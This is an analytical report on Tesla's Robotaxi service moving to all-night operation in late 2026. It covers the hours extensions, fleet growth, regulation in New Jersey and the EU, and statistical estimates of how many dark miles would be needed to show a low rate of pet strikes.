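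The reports usually give the time of the collision, so outsiders can identify those that happened at night. But even with a complete list of struck pets, they could not calculate a rate, because Tesla does not publish how many miles its Robotaxis drive in the dark. The data also omit near misses, which would probably be much more common than strikes and so reveal a problem sooner.

### New Jersey's sensor requirement

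New Jersey lawmakers have proposed requiring fully driverless vehicles to have cameras and two other kinds of sensor, in practice lidar and radar. Bill S1677 and its Assembly counterpart, A3968, would set up a three-year pilot programme for these vehicles, according to the text published by the New Jersey Legislature. Electrek reported that operators would also have to complete 50,000 miles in the state with a safety driver before removing the driver, and tell the state about every crash.

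The requirement would keep Tesla's current Robotaxis out. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist, denied that it was aimed at the company. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla asked residents to oppose the bill, arguing that it would deny people cheaper travel and more independence and that it offered no route to a commercial service.

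Committees in both houses had advanced the bill by 9 July 2026, according to Alvarez's *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet* (2026). The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* predicted that New Jersey would become the first state with such a requirement, but Popa still described it as a bill in early October. The bill would not affect Austin, where Tesla sets its own hours.

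An inspector can easily check a sensor requirement by counting the lidars on a car, but meeting the requirement does not guarantee that the car will detect a small animal. A coarse lidar may get only a point or two from a kitten, and KitKat died under a car with cameras, radar and lidar. A night test with a cat-sized target would measure detection directly and let Tesla try to pass with cameras alone. The test would take more work to design, and passing it on a track would not prove that a car could cope with every street.

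### The European vote on supervised FSD

The European Union's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where member states vote on vehicle approvals, was due to decide on FSD Supervised on 6 October 2026, four days after Musk's post. EU-wide approval required votes from 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing 65% of the population. Popa reported that six countries had already accepted the software by recognising an earlier Dutch approval. The file behind that approval is sealed, so outsiders cannot check how the Dutch authority assessed FSD at night.

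The committee's vote, whatever the result, could not settle whether cameras are enough for a driverless car. FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and remains liable. If the software missed 5% of hazards and an attentive driver caught nine in ten of those, the car and driver together would miss 0.5%, a tenth of what the car would miss alone. A regulator could reasonably approve the supervised system and refuse the driverless one.

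A rejection would not show that the cameras were inadequate either, because the committee might object to how well Tesla keeps drivers attentive.

The driver also helps less with a grey kitten than with most hazards, because a person has trouble seeing it too. If the driver caught only three in ten of the kittens that the software missed, most of those collisions would still happen. Supervised FSD could therefore have a good safety record in Europe overall but a poor one with small animals, particularly if nobody has to report those collisions.

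## From 11 p.m. to 24-hour service, October to December 2026

Tesla kept the 11 p.m. closing time for about two weeks, and less than six weeks after introducing it, was running the Austin service all night. By 17 October the cars ran until midnight, Rockweew reported in *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (2026), on the Brazilian site TecStudio. Around 22 October Tesla moved the closing time to 1 a.m., but late-night passengers could travel only to nearby destinations. It also added the Circuit of the Americas, Austin's motor-racing track, to the service area in time for the Formula 1 Grand Prix, according to Rockweew's *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (2026).

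On Tesla's earnings call of 21 October, Elluswamy told investors that service would soon run until 2 a.m., and around the clock by the end of the year. The 2 a.m. close came within eleven days. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (奇闻风向标, 2026), posted on the Chinese portal Sina on 1 November, reads like Tesla's own advertising. It advertised Cybercab rides home after late weekend nights and listed service until 2 a.m. in seven American cities. Tesla had driverless service in only six cities that day. The seventh may have been the San Francisco area, where cars with human drivers already ran until 2 a.m., or Fort Worth, which opened the next morning.

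Fort Worth's first rides began at 6 a.m., according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), so Tesla's service was probably still closed from 2 to 6 a.m. On 12 November, Tesla began 24-hour service in all eight of its driverless markets: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida.

The dates for the extensions to midnight and 1 a.m. come from reports published just after each change and could be off by a day or so. The reports show only that the extension to 2 a.m. had happened by 1 November. No report up to 5 December described Tesla shortening the hours again, but nobody publishes a log of when the app accepts requests, so a pause of a few hours, such as for a storm, could easily have gone unreported.

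### How much darkness each step added

The table shows how long the Austin service could operate in the dark each day, meaning between the end of civil twilight in the evening and its start in the morning. It uses the same sunset formula as before and assumes that service continued to start at 6 a.m. until 12 November.

| Date (2026) | Closing time | Hours of service | Dark hours within them |
|---|---|---|---|
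| Before the change on 2 October | 10 p.m. | 16 | 3 h 20 min |
| 2 October | 11 p.m. | 17 | 4 h 20 min |
| About 17 October | Midnight | 18 | 5 h 45 min |
| About 22 October | 1 a.m. | 19 | 6 h 55 min |
| By 1 November | 2 a.m. | 20 | 8 h 10 min |
| 12 November | None | 24 | 12 h 25 min |

Dark driving time almost quadrupled in six weeks. Little of the increase was seasonal. If Tesla had kept the 10 p.m. close, the service would have had only about four and a half dark hours a day by 12 November.

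The last step was the largest, and it added hours that Tesla had never offered in Austin. The monitored cars of 2025 and early 2026 had stopped at 2 a.m., so Tesla had no record of paid rides there between 2 and 6 a.m. It may have run test cars at those hours, but it has not published any results.

Local experience may explain why Austin went first in October, but it seems to have mattered less by November. Tesla opened service in San Antonio on 9 November, less than two weeks after first hinting at a launch there, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). Three days later its cars there were running all night. Either Tesla had decided that its software would work on dark streets where it had carried almost no passengers, or it had done enough night driving in San Antonio before the launch, but the company has not said which.

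All-night service arrived about ten weeks after Elluswamy's September forecast of "about a month", but seven weeks before the year-end date he gave investors.

### What Tesla changed, as far as anyone can tell

Musk had called the pet problem the main thing Tesla was trying to solve at night. Forty-one days later, Tesla was running the cars all night. It has never announced that it solved the problem, and in that time it gave no detection rate, test result or explanation of what had improved.

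Software is the most likely explanation for the longer hours, and v15 is the obvious candidate, but Tesla added v15 to the cars in stages. Elluswamy confirmed on the July earnings call that the fleet was already running early builds of it, 华尔街见闻 reported. A few weeks later, Tesla cut the Austin hours to 10 p.m. Some of v15 was therefore not enough for late service, and if software did make the difference, it must have been a part that Tesla added later. Tesla has not said which parts it merged before each change of hours.

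The best clue is the animal-detection update that Musk was promoting by 12 October. The midnight close followed within about five days. That order is consistent with the update having worked, but also with Tesla having already planned a series of extensions and released the update along the way. Tesla has not said whether the update involved more night footage in training, better use of successive frames or a lower threshold for braking. A lower threshold would make the cars stop more often for harmless objects such as paper bags, and passengers might notice the extra stops.

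New hardware is much less likely. On 12 November the Cybercab carried passengers only in Austin, so seven of the eight cities went to 24 hours with Model Ys alone. To improve night vision with new cameras or headlights, Tesla would have had to refit hundreds of those cars within weeks, and nobody reported that it did. The only lighting change advertised in late October was a quiet mode that dims the screen and softens the cabin lights, which doesn't help the car detect a small animal on the road.

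Tesla could also have reduced the risk, even without better animal detection, by having its cars drive more slowly on unlit residential streets. A car can stop from 25 mph in little more than half the distance it needs from 35 mph, so the camera could detect the kitten much later and still leave the car room to stop. Tesla has not said that its cars drive more slowly at night. Riders could check by using a phone to measure the car's speed on the same street at noon and at 3 a.m.

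The limit on late destinations in October may have been a precaution of this kind. Shorter trips mean fewer miles in the dark per passenger, and they keep the cars near the middle of the service area. They also keep the cars closer to chargers and to staff who can collect a stranded one, so the limit is not good evidence that Tesla was worried about the cars' vision. But Tesla was expanding the service area on 2 December, adding Round Rock and Cedar Park, suburbs north of Austin, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

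Tesla extended its hours so quickly in October that it probably wasn't waiting to see how each new hour went. It moved closing time from midnight to 1 a.m. after only about five nights. If the Austin cars together drove 2,500 miles between 11 p.m. and midnight, which is probably an overestimate, they covered 12,500 miles in the new hour over those five nights. At one kitten on the road every 50,000 miles, the figure used earlier for illustration, the whole fleet had only about a one in five chance of meeting even one. Tesla could therefore have learned almost nothing about kittens from the extra hour itself, though it could learn more from its earlier evening hours, other cities, simulation and customers' cars.

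Charging is another possible reason for the order of events. A service that closes overnight can charge its cars then, while a 24-hour service has to charge them in turns. 华尔街见闻 noted that by September Tesla's charging team had begun to use public Supercharger stations at night, when few drivers need them, and was building depots for Robotaxis. But a car that drives 175 miles a day needs less than an hour at a fast charger, so a shortage of charging time is unlikely to have kept the whole fleet off the road for eight hours. Staffing for remote support is harder to rule out, because all eight cities changed on the same day and one support centre working overnight could serve them all.

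### More cars and many more miles

The number of Tesla vehicles that Texas authorises for driverless use more than quadrupled between the Cybercab launch and early December.

| Texas register (2026) | Model Y | Cybercab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 375 | 45 | 420 |
| 21 October | 362 | 449 | 811 |
| 4 December | 734 | 1,224 | 1,958 |

Tesla passed Waymo on the register on 10 November, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297, and a week later it added 200 Cybercabs in a single day. As in September, the register includes cars that carry no passengers. Rockweew gave the fleet as 300 in mid-October, when the number of registered cars was already climbing towards 811. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had only 34 cars in Houston for a newly enlarged area. The area is about 250 square miles, so there was roughly one car for every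 seven square miles, and someone who opens the app there at 4 a.m. may find the service open but no car nearby.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew even faster than the register, from one million miles on 3 September to more than 3.3 million by 21 October. On 2 December the company announced 10 million miles, but called them "autonomous" rather than unsupervised. Kothari noted that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving or testing before the paid service began.

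Any estimate of safety depends on how many of the 10 million miles were unsupervised. If all of them were, the driverless cars averaged about 160,000 miles a day after 21 October, compared with 48,000 a day in the seven weeks before. But by July the whole Robotaxi service, including cars with an employee on board, had covered 2.4 million paid miles, around 2 million of them supervised. Excluding those 2 million miles would cut the later average to about 110,000 a day, and excluding the supervised miles driven in California since July would cut it further.

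In late October, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationwide as Tesla, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). If Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars averaged 150 miles a day, Tesla's fleet was covering about 86,000 miles a day. That is roughly consistent with the fleet's daily mileage rising from 48,000 to more than 100,000.

Growth of this kind raises the expected number of struck animals even if the cars drive no worse. Between 21 October and 4 December, the number of registered cars grew by a factor of 2.4, and the dark hours in Austin's service day slightly more than doubled. If Tesla used the same share of its registered cars and kept them equally busy at all hours, the fleet's total daily driving time in the dark would have grown about fivefold. The true increase is probably smaller, since fewer people want a ride at 4 a.m. than at 9 p.m.

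### The safety record since the extension

There appears to be no public report of a Robotaxi hitting an animal during the new hours. That is mildly encouraging, but the all-night service was only three weeks old at the beginning of December. NHTSA usually publishes crash reports weeks after the event, so most reports on crashes after 12 November would not have been public by then. Some animal strikes may never be reported.

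Tesla's safety claims do not help much with this. In July the company said its driverless cars had covered their first 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). 凤凰网 reported the claim as no major incidents caused by the vehicle itself. Under that wording, killing a cat might not count as major, and if the cat ran out from behind a parked car, Tesla might not regard its vehicle as the cause. The cars also drove those miles before the late hours began.

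None of the mileage totals Tesla announced between July and December separates day from night. In September, 华尔街见闻 had suggested watching whether Tesla would disclose its crash and intervention rates once night service began. No such figures for the night hours had appeared by early December. Interventions matter here because remote staff can help a car that has stopped for something it does not recognise, but they could not react in time to prevent a moving car from hitting a kitten.

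Riders can show that the cars run at 3 a.m. and how smoothly they drive, but little about whether they detect pets. If a car encounters one kitten every 50,000 miles, only one five-mile ride in 10,000 would include one, and the passenger might well miss it. A single video of a car driving straight at an animal in plain view would reveal more than thousands of uneventful rides.

Austin may eventually provide a fairer comparison of the two companies' animal strikes than the national totals do. Lambert reported that Tesla's cars drove more miles there than Waymo's for one week in October, and Musk declared the contest over. Since 12 November both companies have run through the night in Austin, with the same weather and a similar cat population. Their animal strikes would still need adjusting for the streets each company serves, but fleet size and service hours would distort the comparison less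 than they did when Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers".

That autumn, federal regulators at NHTSA were also considering a petition that alleged Robotaxis were speeding in school zones, a concern unrelated to darkness.

### How many dark miles would be enough

Suppose Tesla wanted to show that its cars hit no more than one pet per million miles driven in the dark. If strikes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

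e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one strike per million miles, n has to be 3 million miles driven in the dark without a strike.

If Tesla's driverless cars cover 125,000 miles a day and 40% of those miles are in the dark, they would add 50,000 dark miles a day and reach 3 million in 60 days, around 11 January 2027. Both the daily mileage and the dark share are assumptions, because Tesla publishes neither. By 5 December, the cars would have driven about 1.15 million dark miles since 24-hour service began. Even with no strikes over that distance, the true rate could still be one every 380,000 miles.

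Tesla could still make its case after a single strike, but it would need about 4.7 million dark miles instead of 3 million, because the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If Tesla learns of only half the animals its cars hit, the limit with no known strikes is 6/n, and the required distance doubles from 3 million to 6 million miles.

One strike per million miles is also not a very demanding standard for a growing fleet. At 50,000 miles driven in the dark each day, it allows one struck pet every 20 days, and a fleet ten times the size could hit one every other day without exceeding it. Matching the rough estimate for Waymo would take about 55 million miles without a strike, or about three years of night driving at 50,000 miles a day.

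The calculation assumes that the car's software stays the same over all of those miles, but Tesla updates it every few weeks. The older miles could overstate the risk of a collision after an update that improves animal detection, or understate it after one that reduces needless braking. At one kitten every 50,000 miles, 3 million miles in the dark would include only about 60 encounters, and 60 encounters without a collision would put an upper limit of 5% on the chance of a collision in each. Instead of waiting for those miles, Tesla could run 60 trials with a cat-sized dummy on a closed street in a few nights, with the dummy's colour, the lighting and the car's speed all known, and repeat them after every update.
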